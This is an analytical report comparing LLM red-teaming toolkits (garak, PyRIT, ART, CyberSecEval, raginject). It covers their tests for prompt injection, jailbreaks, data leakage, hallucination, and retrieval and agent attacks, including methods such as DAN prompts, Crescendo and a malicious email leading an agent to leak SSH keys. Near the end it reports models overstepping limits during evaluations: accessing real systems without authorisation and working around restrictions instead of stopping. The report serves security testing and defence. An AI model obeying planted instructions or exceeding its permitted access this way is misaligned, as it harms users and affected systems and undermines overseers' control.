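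In the walkthrough in garak's *Prompt injection*, a scan of GPT-2 produced 1,000 outputs. About one in five outputs from the most successful probe contained the phrase the model had been told to print. In the example of a hit, GPT-2 had copied the command as well as the phrase. GPT-2 is a plain text predictor, so it may have been repeating its input without following any instruction, which is another weakness of using the phrase as a proxy for successful injection.

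AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a garak scan of Essential AI's model rnj-1-instruct. The model printed one of the slogans in 219 of 256 outputs (86%), so it is clearly easy to divert. However, the original task and the instruction that replaced it arrived in the same user message, and a model could reasonably read the second as a change of mind. In a default scan of a bare model, there is also only garak's one-line placeholder to override, so the scan shows little about whether a customer could override the supermarket assistant's rule about recipes.

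PyRIT suits that question better. None of the ten scenarios in Microsoft's mid-2026 list is specifically about direct injection, so the tester writes the objective, such as getting the limerick about trains, and picks a scorer that checks for it. Converters and attack strategies then vary how PyRIT prompts the model. This measures the override directly instead of through a proxy, but only for the objectives the tester thinks of.

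Meta describes two sets of injection prompts in CyberSecEval 4, an English-only text set and a visual set in which the malicious instructions combine text and images. The port by Inspect Evals has no image task and uses a multilingual set of 1,004 items. Its system prompts include an instruction to keep some information secret, and a grading model checks whether the answer reveals it. Disclosing a secret is closer to real harm than printing a slogan, and the set also tests for data leakage. But an injection that got the assistant to insult a customer without revealing the secret would not count as a success.

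The port's published results are hard to interpret because the maintainers do not state whether a high score is good. In the April 2026 run, five models had "accuracy" scores between 0.087 and 0.217 on a sample of 23 items. GPT-5.4 scored 0.174, or 4 of 23. If accuracy is the share of harmless answers, as it is on the suite's attack-compliance task, GPT-5.4 revealed the secret 19 times. If accuracy is the share of successful injections, it revealed the secret four times. Readers would need to check the scoring code before using these figures.

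### Encoded text, where garak and PyRIT overlap

Garak's encoding module also belongs under prompt injection, and PyRIT's encoding scenario is based on it. Garak's development documentation lists 20 encodings, and an answer fails if it contains the decoded text.

This is another proxy, since repeating a hidden string is different from obeying a hidden command. The development documentation describes newer "Intent" versions of these probes, off by default, which hide an instruction and check whether the target acts on it. In some of them, the encoding affects the result. Morse code drops certain characters, so the instruction may arrive damaged, and the leetspeak version is randomised, so the text changes between runs.

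NVIDIA's example results for this module show how a more capable model can appear less secure. ChatGPT was much more susceptible than text-babbage-001, an older GPT-3 model, which failed on only two encodings, MIME and quoted-printable. Quoted-printable leaves plain English text unchanged, so the older model probably had little or nothing to decode. It seems to have passed the other tests because it could not read the encoded text.

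A team that has run garak's encoding probes gains little from PyRIT's encoding scenario. All 17 encodings that Microsoft lists for development version 0.12.1 have a counterpart in garak, and the three that only garak has are off by default. Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.encoding_scenario* loads its slurs and web snippets from a folder named after garak and includes a comment that the attacks are "the same as Garak encoding attacks". PyRIT's version adds an unencoded baseline as a control. Garak's documentation lists no such control among its encoding probes, so a team that runs only one of the two has a reason to choose PyRIT's.

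### Jailbreaks

Garak and PyRIT both have fixed jailbreak prompts and adaptive attacks, while ART and CyberSecEval have neither. CyberSecEval sends its requests for help with cyberattacks without trying to bypass the model's safety training, so a model that refuses them all could still comply after a jailbreak.

The best-known fixed prompts in garak are the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family, which users of early ChatGPT passed around in numbered versions. Garak also has a module called grandma, and a newer edition of NVIDIA's *Probe Reference* lists another called doctor. These prompts make a good regression test, because if a model that used to resist them starts to fail, something has gone wrong. Passing them means much less, because developers have had years to train against them. The maintainers seem to agree, since an earlier edition of the *Probe Reference* places DAN versions 6.2 to 9.0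 in tier 9, outside the two tiers that feed garak's summary score, and does not mark them as defaults.

PyRIT's equivalent is its jailbreak scenario, which uses a collection of known templates. Public collections tend to include templates copied from one another, so a team should check the two lists for overlap before counting a pass on both as independent evidence.

PyRIT's larger contribution is in multi-turn attacks. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* lists six methods: Red Teaming, Crescendo, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), Multi-Prompt Sending, Chunked Request and Barge-In. Only the first three use a second model to adapt each message to the target's last reply. Multi-Prompt Sending follows a fixed script, so it is a static attack despite taking several turns. Microsoft credits Crescendo to Russinovich and colleagues (2024) and TAP to Mehrotra and colleagues (2023).

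Microsoft says multi-turn attacks tend to draw out harmful answers more reliably than single-turn ones. That is plausible, but the examples on the same page are too small to support it. In two demonstrations from June 2026, each limited to two turns, a Red Teaming attack failed and a Crescendo attack succeeded. The Crescendo attack's objective was lock picking, which a model might well have discussed if asked directly, and the demonstration includes no direct request for comparison.

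Garak has adaptive jailbreaks too, including its own versions of TAP and GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* presents the method as imitating how ordinary users exploit a conversation, which most earlier automated attacks did not do. Garak's version of GOAT is off by default, so a standard scan does not include it. When turned on, it picks five goals at random from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tries each one for up to five turns. The attacker is a small model with four billion parameters.

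With only five goals, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of the attack success rate, and two scans may draw different goals. The turn limit also matters, since PyRIT's RedTeamingAttack allows ten turns by default.

One of GOAT's settings can also hide successes. Garak may run several parallel conversations about one goal. By default, it stops when any of them succeeds and sends that turn's answers to the detector. It can instead wait until every conversation has ended, but then the detector receives only the last turn's answers. If three of five conversations succeed on the second turn and the other two never do, the three successes are missing from the report. Garak's developers warn about this, but readers can't tell from the final score alone.

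Running TAP in both toolkits is less wasteful than repeating the encoding tests, because this adaptive attack generates new prompts each time and its results can change with the attacker model, judge and search limits. But both runs use the same method, so a team with a limited budget would probably learn more by pairing TAP with a different one.

Testing a model against known jailbreaks cannot show that it will resist new ones. The ready-made goals are also about general harms, such as violence or illegal activity, so a bank whose chatbot must never recommend a particular investment has to write that objective itself.

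### Data leakage

An AI system can leak secrets from several places. The model may have memorised training text in its weights, the system prompt is sent with each request, and customer records usually sit in a database. A test of one place can miss a serious leak from another.

Garak's leakreplay module tests whether a model reproduces its training text, using passages from *Harry Potter*, other literature, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. For each source, one test removes a name from a passage and has the model fill it in, and another gives the start of a passage and checks whether the model continues it correctly. A right answer suggests that the passage was in the training data, but a model could also have learned a character's name from reviews or inferred it from the context.

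A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a text, because filling in a few missing names cannot measure how much of a book someone could extract. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* reports a much more thorough test, in which Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect better refusals rather than less memorization.

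A second module, divergence, prompts the model to repeat a word many times. Researchers had found that ChatGPT sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced what looked like training data. Garak's detector counts a hit when the answer adds other content after the repetition. It does not compare that content with actual training data, so newly generated text could count as a leak.

The same module contains a similar-looking probe, RepeatedToken, which garak describes as a stress test for unstable output. Its detector flags answers that are longer than 2,000 characters, repeat a pattern or contain citations that look fake. A model that repeats a word as instructed would therefore pass the leakage test but could fail the stability test.

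This may explain the results for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AVID records that it passed the leakage test 36 times out of 36, but passed RepeatedToken only 54 times out of 256. AVID describes RepeatedToken as a test of whether the model leaks data, although the detector did not look for leaked data. Someone who relied on that description would conclude that the model leaked data 79% of the time.

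**System prompts.** Garak's sysprompt_extraction module takes up to 50 sample prompts from public collections, gives each to the target as its system prompt and tries to make the target reveal it. This measures a model's general tendency to reveal its instructions, but does not test an application's own system prompt, which is often the one the team wants to protect.

The score is the share of the prompt's four-character strings that appear in the answer, according to garak's documentation of the detector. Take the system prompt "Discuss only recipes." It has 21 characters and therefore 18 strings of four characters, such as "disc" and "iscu". If the model answers "I may only talk about cooking.", it has given the rule away completely, but the answer contains just three of the 18 strings:

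score = 3 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.17

This counts as a pass at garak's usual threshold of 0.5. The method is good at catching word-for-word copies, which matter if the prompt contains a password. It is poor at catching paraphrases, and a paraphrase is enough for a competitor who wants to know the assistant's rules.

**Personal data.** Garak's propile module checks whether a model has memorised people's contact details. It follows *ProPILE*, a 2023 paper that proposed letting people test a model with their own data. The probes give the model a name, sometimes with one or two other details, and ask for a missing one, such as an email address. The detector accepts both exact and approximate matches with the known answer.

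Every probe in this module is off by default. garak's developers recommend using them when there is reason to think the details were in the training data, and they warn that a model may produce the right answer by coincidence. Many companies build email addresses from first and last names, for example, so a model that has never seen an employee's address could still guess it. The module also doesn't test for leaks of data that the application holds outside the model, so a hotel assistant that tells one guest what another ordered could pass every test.

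ART's membership inference attacks look for statistical signs that a record was in the training data, such as unusual confidence in the model's prediction for it. Their success is measured by how far their guesses beat chance, which is 50% if half of the tested records were in the training set. A hospital's model can be vulnerable to these attacks without ever printing a patient's details. The attacks are for classifiers and similar models, so they cannot fill the gaps in garak's chatbot tests.

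PyRIT tests for leaks of training, personal and confidential data in a single scenario. With the usual default of four objectives per dataset, each kind of data gets one or two objectives at most, and the overall success rate does not show which kind leaked. Testers can add objectives about the application's own secrets, and for a finished product these objectives are the most useful leakage tests in any of the four toolkits.

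The remedies also differ, so results for each kind of leak should stay separate. Removing duplicate passages from training data may reduce memorisation, but it won't stop an assistant from reciting its system prompt. Neither removing duplicates nor protecting the system prompt would fix a database that lets one customer read another's orders.

### Hallucination

Garak is the only one of the four toolkits with dedicated hallucination tests. The most relevant to security is packagehallucination, which prompts the target for code and checks whether the code imports software packages that do not exist. Almost anyone can register an unused name in a public package collection. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) explains that attackers can question a popular model, collect the package names it tends to invent and register malicious software under them, which developers who trust the model's code then install.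 *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), a larger study, found invented packages to be a persistent and systemic problem.

The garak probes cover seven programming languages, all on by default: Dart, JavaScript, Perl, Python, Raku, Ruby and Rust. The detectors check whether a package exists using lists saved on fixed dates. The dates in garak's settings are 31 October 2024 for Python, JavaScript and Ruby, 7 March 2025 for Rust, and 11 August 2025 for Dart, Perl and Raku. A genuine Python package from 2026 therefore counts as invented, which penalises newer models because they are more likely to know about recent packages. One advantage of an old list is that the detector still flags an invented name if an attacker registers it after the list was saved.

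The test also doesn't check whether a real package suits the task. An answer that imports an abandoned package, or a malicious one already on the list, would pass.

garak's misleading module makes false statements to the target and checks whether the target refutes them. Its main detector is a trained model, because a refutation can take many forms. The test catches models that go along with a user's false claims, but not models that make false statements unprompted.

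A third module, snowball, contains questions that earlier chatbots tended to answer confidently and wrongly. They are about prime numbers, US senators who do not exist and impossible flight routes. Only a short version of the flight test runs by default, according to garak's documentation. The correct answer in that test is always that no such route exists, so a model that says "no" to everything gets a perfect score.

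The detector checks how the answer begins, as with the prime-number question put to GPT-3.5, so it could pass a model that works through the flights first and then wrongly concludes that the journey is possible. garak's detector descriptions are also confusing. According to them, DontStartYes requires a "yes", the opposite of what its name and the flight test imply. AVID records that rnj-1-instruct passed the flight test 100 times out of 100, which might show that the model reasons well about flights or only that it doesn't begin its answers with "yes".

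Factual tests such as AA-Omniscience instead measure what a model does when it does not know the answer to an ordinary question. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a firm that tests models independently, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, which is different from the share of all answers that are false. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 false answers and admits ignorance about 16 times.

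None of garak's three modules measures whether a model invents facts when it should admit that it does not know. A model could recommend only real packages, reject every false claim and recognise every impossible flight, and still invent a date or a court case. A team worried about factual errors needs a factual test, preferably with questions from its own field.

Microsoft describes PyRIT in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools as a way to assess "fabrication/ungrounded content", including hallucination. A tester can do this by writing questions and a scorer that checks the answers against known facts, but none of the ten ready-made scenarios is devoted to it. An older list in Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* includes misinformation as harmful content, but writing a false story on request is a different problem from stating falsehoods by mistake. CyberSecEval checks for wrong answers to questions about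 malware and threat reports, but neither it nor ART has a test specifically for invented facts.

### Coverage by toolkit

An asterisk in this table marks tests for which garak and PyRIT use the same published material. "Own objective" means the tester has to write the test.

| Risk | garak 0.18.0 (current in December 2026) | PyRIT scenarios and attacks (mid-2026, before version 1.0) | ART 1.20.1 (released July 2025) | CyberSecEval 4 (released 2025; Inspect port as of April 2026) |
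|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Planted phrases, encoded text* | Encoded text*, own objective | None | Text and image sets; 1,004 multilingual items in the Inspect port |
| Jailbreaks: fixed prompts | DAN, grandma, doctor and others, some off by default | Jailbreak templates | None | None |
| Jailbreaks: adaptive attacks | TAP, GOAT (off by default) and others | Red Teaming, Crescendo, TAP | None | None |
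| Leakage: training text | Replay of books and news, repeated words | Leakage scenario | None | None |
| Leakage: system prompt | Public sample prompts only | Own objective | None | Secrets in the system prompt (Inspect port) |
| Leakage: personal data | Known contact details, off by default | Leakage scenario | Inference of missing attributes, conventional models only | None |
| Leakage: membership in training data | Indirectly, through replay | None | Membership inference, conventional models only | None |
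| Hallucination | Invented packages, false claims, impossible flight routes | Own objective | None | None |

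## Can the toolkits test retrieval pipelines and agents?

Garak, PyRIT and CyberSecEval can all test whether a model follows an instruction hidden in a document. Only PyRIT has a ready-made way to put that document into a running application, and none of the three separately measures whether the application's search would have found it. A toolkit can easily collect and score an agent's reply, but the harm comes from what the agent does with its tools, which garak and PyRIT mostly can't detect. ART has no test for retrieval pipelines or agents. Its poisoning attacks tamper with training data, whereas planting a document leaves the model unchanged.

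### Two stages of an attack through a document store

Most retrieval pipelines search by meaning. When a visitor asks the museum's help desk about opening hours, the retriever turns the question into an embedding, finds the passages in the store whose embeddings lie closest to it, and gives the best few to the model along with the question. Anyone who can add to the store, such as a caterer who uploads a menu, can try to slip in an instruction. The attack works only if the retriever ranks the planted passage among the best few and the model then obeys it:

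end-to-end rate = retrieval rate × obedience rate

The obedience rate here is the share of *retrieved* documents that the model obeys. raginject, a free tool for testing retrieval pipelines, reports the two rates separately. In an example from *raginject*, the documentation for version 0.12.0, the retriever returned 19 of 52 planted documents and the model obeyed 11 of those 19:

(19 ÷ 52) × (11 ÷ 19) = 11 ÷ 52 ≈ 21%

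The resistance rate for this run depends on whether attacks that the model never saw count as successful defences. If they do, the pipeline resisted 41 of 52 attacks, or 79%. raginject's main score leaves out the 33 documents that the model never saw, which gives 8 of 19, or 42%. The lower figure is better evidence about the model, but it is based on only 19 documents. If those were a random sample of attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the obedience rate would run from about 36% to 77%.

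The end-to-end rate alone also doesn't show which part of a pipeline needs repair. These two imaginary pipelines have the same rate:

| Pipeline | Retrieval rate | Obedience rate | End-to-end rate | End-to-end rate if the retriever returns every planted document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Pipeline A is safe only as long as its search doesn't retrieve the documents attackers write. A better attacker would make little difference to Pipeline B, because its retriever already returns nearly everything.

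To measure both stages, raginject works through the application's own store:

1. It writes a document with a planted instruction into the store.
2. It asks the application an ordinary question.
3. It looks for the planted document in the list of sources that the application returns.
4. If the document is there, it checks the answer for a marker phrase that the instruction asked for.
5. It deletes the document.

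The third step works only if the application returns its sources. If it never does, raginject warns the user but still scores every answer, so a document the retriever missed counts as one the model resisted. The whole procedure is also optional. By default, raginject passes the planted document directly to the application as if the retriever had found it, which tests only whether the model obeys the document.

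A retrieval rate applies only to the document store it was measured on. Almost any document can reach the top five in a collection of a few dozen, but it has far more competition in a collection of a few hundred thousand. The rate also depends on how the tester writes the document. raginject's developer planted altered copies of real pages in a collection of 3,914 pages, and these reached the top four only about half the time. In a worst-case setting, which assumes that the attacker knows the user's question in advance, the planted document reached the top four in all 12 trials.

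When raginject plants a tampered copy of a real page, the original stays in the store, so the model may see both versions side by side. The developer expects this to make the model less likely to obey the injected instructions. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though a successful one is still real.

### Which stage each toolkit tests

| Tool | How the planted text reaches the model | What it tests |
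|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0, latentinjection probes | Inside a single prompt | Obedience |
| CyberSecEval 4, injection tests | Inside the user's message or an image | Obedience |
| PyRIT, cross-domain injection workflow | Through a file store or an application's upload page | Both stages together, if the application searches its store |
| ART 1.20.1 | No such test | Neither |
| raginject 0.12.0, default mode | In place of a search result | Obedience |
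| raginject 0.12.0, corpus mode | Through the application's own store | Both stages, separately |

Garak builds each latentinjection prompt from a task, such as summarising a text, and a document with an instruction buried in it. The documents include CVs, company reports, legal passages and facts about the Eiffel Tower, and some probes string several short passages together to resemble search results. According to garak's documentation, the attack succeeds if the answer contains a set phrase, for example that the Tower has been sold to Italy. A summary that quotes the phrase to dismiss it would also count as a success. Garak's probes for direct injection have the same weakness.

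Results can vary greatly with the task. AVID (2026) records that LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from the company Liquid AI, passed 253 of 256 times on the Eiffel Tower probe (a 1% failure rate) but only 130 of 256 times on a probe about translation from English to Chinese (49%). Both probes test whether a model obeys text inside a prompt. A translator has to deal with every sentence it is given, so in some of the 126 failures the model may have carried the planted phrase into its translation without obeying anything. Even so, testing a pipeline on one task is not enough to assume that the result holds for another.

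A user can also send these prompts to a finished retrieval pipeline, but the document still arrives in the user's own message. The test would therefore bypass any defence that labels retrieved text as untrusted or filters it before the model sees it.

CyberSecEval also sends its injections straight to the model. Meta reports results separately for direct and indirect injection, and by technique, so developers can see whether a model resists injections from users but follows those in documents. When the tests first appeared in 2024, Bhatt and colleagues found that 26% to 41% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. Those figures combine direct and indirect injections, and the models tested have long since been replaced.

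Obedience also depends on what the developer tells the model. raginject's developer ran 52 planted documents against five models, first without a defence and then with a system prompt that included one. A language model rechecked every apparent success. The scores are the share of attacks that each model resisted:

| Model | No defence | Defensive system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 85% |
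| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 100% |

The models are no longer current, and the developer warns against reading the table as a safety ranking. Adding a single untuned system prompt raised two of the scores by 54 points. Garak's one-line placeholder contains no such defence, so a latentinjection scan of a bare model could badly underestimate how well the finished application resists injection.

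### PyRIT's workflow and raginject's table

PyRIT comes closest to a full test. Its cross-domain injection workflow automates both steps of the gardening article example, storing the malicious content and having the assistant read it. A manual version pauses so that a person can trigger the second step and paste in the result, which helps when a product has no interface for scripts.

Whether planting a file tests retrieval depends on the application. The demonstration in PyRIT's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow* uploads a text file to cloud storage and prompts the model to read and summarise the stored files. The planted file does not have to compete with others to be retrieved, so the demonstration tests only whether the model obeys the instructions in it.

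PyRIT's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA)* uses a more realistic target, an "AI Recruiter" that picks the best candidate for a job. According to Kutal (2025), the recruiter combines GPT-4o with ChromaDB, a database that searches by meaning. PyRIT uploads a CV containing hidden text, then prompts the recruiter to pick a candidate.

The printed run shows why the two stages need separate scores. The planted CV tied for the closest match in the search, at a distance of 0.3151, with another numbered file that was probably an earlier upload of the same CV. The next candidate, Joel Daniels, was further away at 0.4756. But the recruiter gave both numbered files a match score of 0, gave Daniels 5 out of 10, and chose Daniels. The attack passed the first stage and failed the second, but PyRIT's result has no field for recording the two outcomes separately. Readers can work them out only because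 this application returns its search distances.

The demonstration also uses the term "injection" loosely. The hidden text claims false qualifications but gives the model no instructions, so it tests whether false claims can fool the recruiter. Such claims are a real danger for an employer, but a model that detects all of them could still follow a hidden instruction.

*raginject* includes a table, dated October 2026, that compares it with rival tools. Its developer has an interest in the outcome, so the entries are worth checking. According to the table, neither garak nor PyRIT has a built-in way to plant documents in the user's real store or to score whether the retriever found them. Garak's documentation supports both entries, since its probes never touch a store. The entry on scoring is also right for PyRIT, whose reference pages say the workflow returns the application's response, an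 optional score and the response from the first target.

The claim that PyRIT cannot plant documents is too harsh. raginject defines "not built in" as missing from a tool's documented features, but PyRIT documents two demonstrations that write a file to a live system and then make an application process it. PyRIT users have to connect the workflow to their own application, but so do raginject users unless their pipeline uses LangChain or LlamaIndex, the two frameworks for which raginject supplies connectors. The table is otherwise fair to raginject's rivals. It recommends garak and PyRIT for jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, which raginject does not attempt, and PyRIT for generating new attacks. It leaves out CyberSecEval.

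### How much protection retrieval gives

If retrievers rarely return planted documents, a test that skips retrieval exaggerates the danger. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., USENIX Security 2026) investigated whether an attacker can reliably get planted text retrieved. Earlier studies had often skipped this step. Ordinary malicious text rarely comes up in response to natural questions, so it was unclear how much the threat mattered outside the laboratory.

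The researchers assumed a weak attacker, who could use the embedding model as any customer can but could not see inside it. They tested eight embedding models, both open and proprietary, on 11 benchmarks. The retrievers returned the planted text almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per targeted question. An attacker who can't predict what users will ask would have to target many questions, but at that price a thousand would cost $210.

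Chang and colleagues then tested complete attacks. In one, a user made a natural request to a multi-agent system for a summary of emails on frequent topics. A single malicious email led GPT-4o to leak SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote computers, in more than 80% of attempts. The figure applies to one workflow and one older model, and a newer model might obey less often. The retrieval result is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns the search, which the developer may leave unchanged when replacing the chat model. The defences the researchers tried did not stop the malicious text from being retrieved.

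This partly justifies tests that skip retrieval. If an attacker can almost guarantee that the injected text is retrieved, the end-to-end success rate is close to the rate at which the model obeys that text, which garak and CyberSecEval try to measure. In raginject's example, if the retriever had returned all 52 documents and the model had obeyed them at the same 58% rate, about 30 attacks would have succeeded instead of 11. The estimate is rough because a model may treat text written to rank well differently from ordinary text.

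It also makes passing a test that includes retrieval less reassuring. If a team plants 50 ordinary documents containing attacks and the retriever ignores them all, the team has learned that careless attackers will probably fail, but nothing about the model, which never saw an attack. The team should also give the model the documents directly.

Because garak and CyberSecEval skip retrieval, they also can't measure defenses of the search itself, such as restricting who can add documents or filtering new ones. Their planted text never enters the document store, so these defenses would not improve their results.

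### What an agent says and what it does

The leaked SSH keys also show why agents need different tests. A chatbot that obeys a malicious email might write something false or offensive, but an agent can send the keys to a stranger and then write a polite summary. A judge that reads only the summary would pass the agent. It could also wrongly fail an agent that promises to delete next week's meetings but never uses its calendar.

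The most detailed public assessment of any of the four toolkits for this purpose is by the Cloud Security Alliance, working with the OWASP AI Exchange, an open AI security project. In June 2026 they compared PyRIT with the requirements of their own guide to testing agents. They installed it in an isolated container, connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4 and models on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and wrote prompts about false memories, higher privileges, new goals and misuse of tools. One judge scored yes or no, and another used a five-point scale.

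Their capability table separates the threats that PyRIT can test through conversation from those that require a view of the agent itself:

| Test | PyRIT's support | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Role escalation | Supported | Tester must write the prompts |
| Memory poisoning | Supported | Judges only the model's answers |
| Goal manipulation | Supported | Uses Crescendo's gradual escalation |
| Tool misuse | Partial | Cannot observe tool calls |
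| Behaviour over long tasks | Partial | No built-in check for gradual change |
| Tracking the agent's internal state | None | Needs custom integration |
| Coordination among several agents | None | Tests one target at a time |

"Supported" has a limited meaning in the first two rows. The evaluators explain that PyRIT does not execute or control agents, and that any roles, memories and permissions in these tests are simulated. A role test tells the model that it is now an administrator without changing any account. A memory test tells the model that it received some approval last week, then checks how easily it accepts this false claim. None of the sample scripts carries out real memory poisoning, which puts the claim into storage that the agent consults later, perhaps in a conversation with someone else.

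The sample scripts also connect to GPT-4 without attaching any tools. A model with no access to a database cannot alter one, so agreeing to alter it is harmless in itself. A refusal is just as hard to interpret, because the model might refuse on principle or only because it has no database. The same model might behave differently with a working tool and a task to finish.

The report puts PyRIT's support at 80% for testing agents through prompts and 40% for validating the whole system. These figures appear to be the evaluators' judgements, since the table behind them has ratings such as "high" and "medium" and no numerical scores.

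An appendix also lists 18 refusals, one successful attack and one unclear answer for 20 false-memory prompts. For 20 tool-misuse prompts, it lists 19 refusals, no successes and one unclear answer. Both sets of figures appear under the heading "Expected Output Format", so they may be invented to show what a report would look like, and they aren't reliable evidence of how GPT-4 performed.

The planned 20 prompts are too few to meet the stated goal of showing that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time. If none of 20 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 attempts with no successes.

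The evaluation also predates PyRIT 1.0, and its criticism of the narrow choice of targets no longer holds. PyRIT can now reach more applications, but that doesn't by itself show what an agent does inside them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up article, recommends recording the agent's actual tool calls and comparing them with PyRIT's log of its replies. That would catch both the agent that leaked a key while replying politely and the one that claimed to have used the calendar but never did.

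### Garak's agent probe

Garak's agent_breaker probe, which AppSec Santa says was added in version 0.15.0, targets an agent's tools through conversation. The user describes the agent's purpose and tools in a file, or garak prompts the agent to list its tools. An attacker model then looks for a weakness in each tool and writes a request that might exploit it. By default, the probe makes up to five attempts per tool.

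The probe goes further than the Cloud Security Alliance's scripts because the user can connect a real agent with real tools. But it is off by default, so an ordinary garak scan of an agent leaves it out. It tests only the tools that the agent lists in reply to garak's prompt. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the attacker can learn from earlier failures but cannot build trust over several messages. The attacks come in the user's messages, so the probe doesn't test attacks in emails or web pages that the agent reads while working.

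Here too, the verdict is based on text. According to garak's documentation, a language model reads the agent's reply and decides whether the attack succeeded, counting a partial success as a success if its confidence is high enough. If the agent falsely claims to have changed a file, the model has no record of the file to check the claim against.

Garak's default settings make this check less independent than its documentation suggests. The attacker and the judge are the same model, gpt-oss-120b, although garak's developers recommend using different ones. The probe also saves its own verdicts during the attack, and the detector normally reuses them to avoid repeating the work. A user who wants an independent judgement therefore has to change the settings and probably rejudge the saved answers.

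Garak's headline rate can also mislead, because it combines the results for all tools and attempts. Suppose an agent has four tools and gives one answer per attempt. Three tools withstand five attempts each, and the fourth is compromised on the first attempt. Garak would report 15 passes out of 16, or 94%, even though an attacker has taken over one of the four tools, which could be the one that sends payments.

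### Tests that can see tool calls

Microsoft's Foundry service, which uses PyRIT's attack strategies, checks more than the reply. The agent tests that Microsoft released as a preview in November 2025 cover four risks:

- *Sensitive data leakage*: Foundry fills simulated databases and password stores with artificial secrets, then tries to get the agent to disclose them.
- *Prohibited actions*: it tries to make the agent break the developer's rules, for example by changing a password without approval. It checks the output of tool calls as well as the agent's answers.
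- *Task adherence*: it checks whether the agent pursued the right goal, followed the rules and used the permitted tools and steps.
- *Indirect injection*: it hides attacks in artificial emails and documents, passes them to the agent through mock tool calls, and checks whether the agent carries them out.

To test for prohibited actions, Foundry drafts a list of forbidden and risky actions, which a person has to confirm before the test starts. As with garak's scans, someone has to supply the policy, such as whether an agent may issue a refund without asking.

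Foundry's design avoids the main problem with PyRIT's text-based tests, but its simulated tools have limitations. The hidden instruction arrives in the mock tool's output, so the test skips retrieval. A simulated database may also accept a command that the real one would block, or lack a permission that the real one grants by mistake. The leakage judge counts any text in the format of sensitive data, whether or not the data is real, so an agent that makes up a bank account number fails even though it has leaked nothing. Separating real leaks from invented data helps a developer decide what to fix, since better access controls will not stop an agent from inventing numbers.

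Tests written in RAMPART, the PyRIT-based framework for engineers, can also examine an agent's tool calls and their side effects. An adapter connects the framework to the agent. Microsoft lists only indirect injection as an included attack type, so teams have to add tests for other threats.

According to Microsoft's documentation, RAMPART changes the verdict on an injection test from "safe" to "undetermined" when the adapter can see only the agent's replies and those replies look harmless. This is a sensible way to handle missing evidence. Garak and PyRIT's text-based judges would record the same conversation as a failed attack. If every toolkit followed RAMPART's rule, many of the apparent passes in agent tests might become "undetermined".

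Repeated trials also matter, because an agent that only just meets the 80% standard in Microsoft's RAMPART example still fails one run in five. If the runs are independent, an attacker who sends five malicious emails has a 67% chance of at least one working (1 − 0.8⁵). An 80% standard may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a bad summary, but it is far too lenient for an agent that can transfer money.

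None of the four toolkits has a ready-made test that reproduces the attack on the email system from start to finish, with a real search, several agents and a check on whether the keys left the computer. A tester could build much of such a test with PyRIT's workflow, RAMPART's view of tool calls and a separate check on retrieval. Benchmarks designed for agents include their own tasks and tools, so they can examine an agent's actions more directly.

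### Why agent tests need isolation

A test that persuades an agent to delete a customer's record may actually delete it, whereas one that persuades a chatbot to say something offensive only leaves the text in a log. More effective attacks can do more damage when the target is an agent. This risk applies to garak's agent probe whenever the agent's tools are live.

An agent can cause trouble in outside systems even when the tester didn't intend to involve them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

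In a follow-up on the incidents, Anthropic described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, did not hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic then altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions, so a tester can't count on an agent to hold back once it suspects that the systems are real.

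Cybersecurity exercises are an extreme case, because the model's task is to attack something. But in October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

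Isolation can fail because of ordinary configuration mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found several such mistakes, which models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company also added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking network access and monitoring agents protect against different mistakes, so teams testing powerful agents have reason to use both.

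Retrieval tests need similar care, on a smaller scale. raginject deletes each planted document after asking the related question, but a crash can leave some behind. A real user might then receive an answer based on one. Its developer recommends running it on a test or staging copy of the store.

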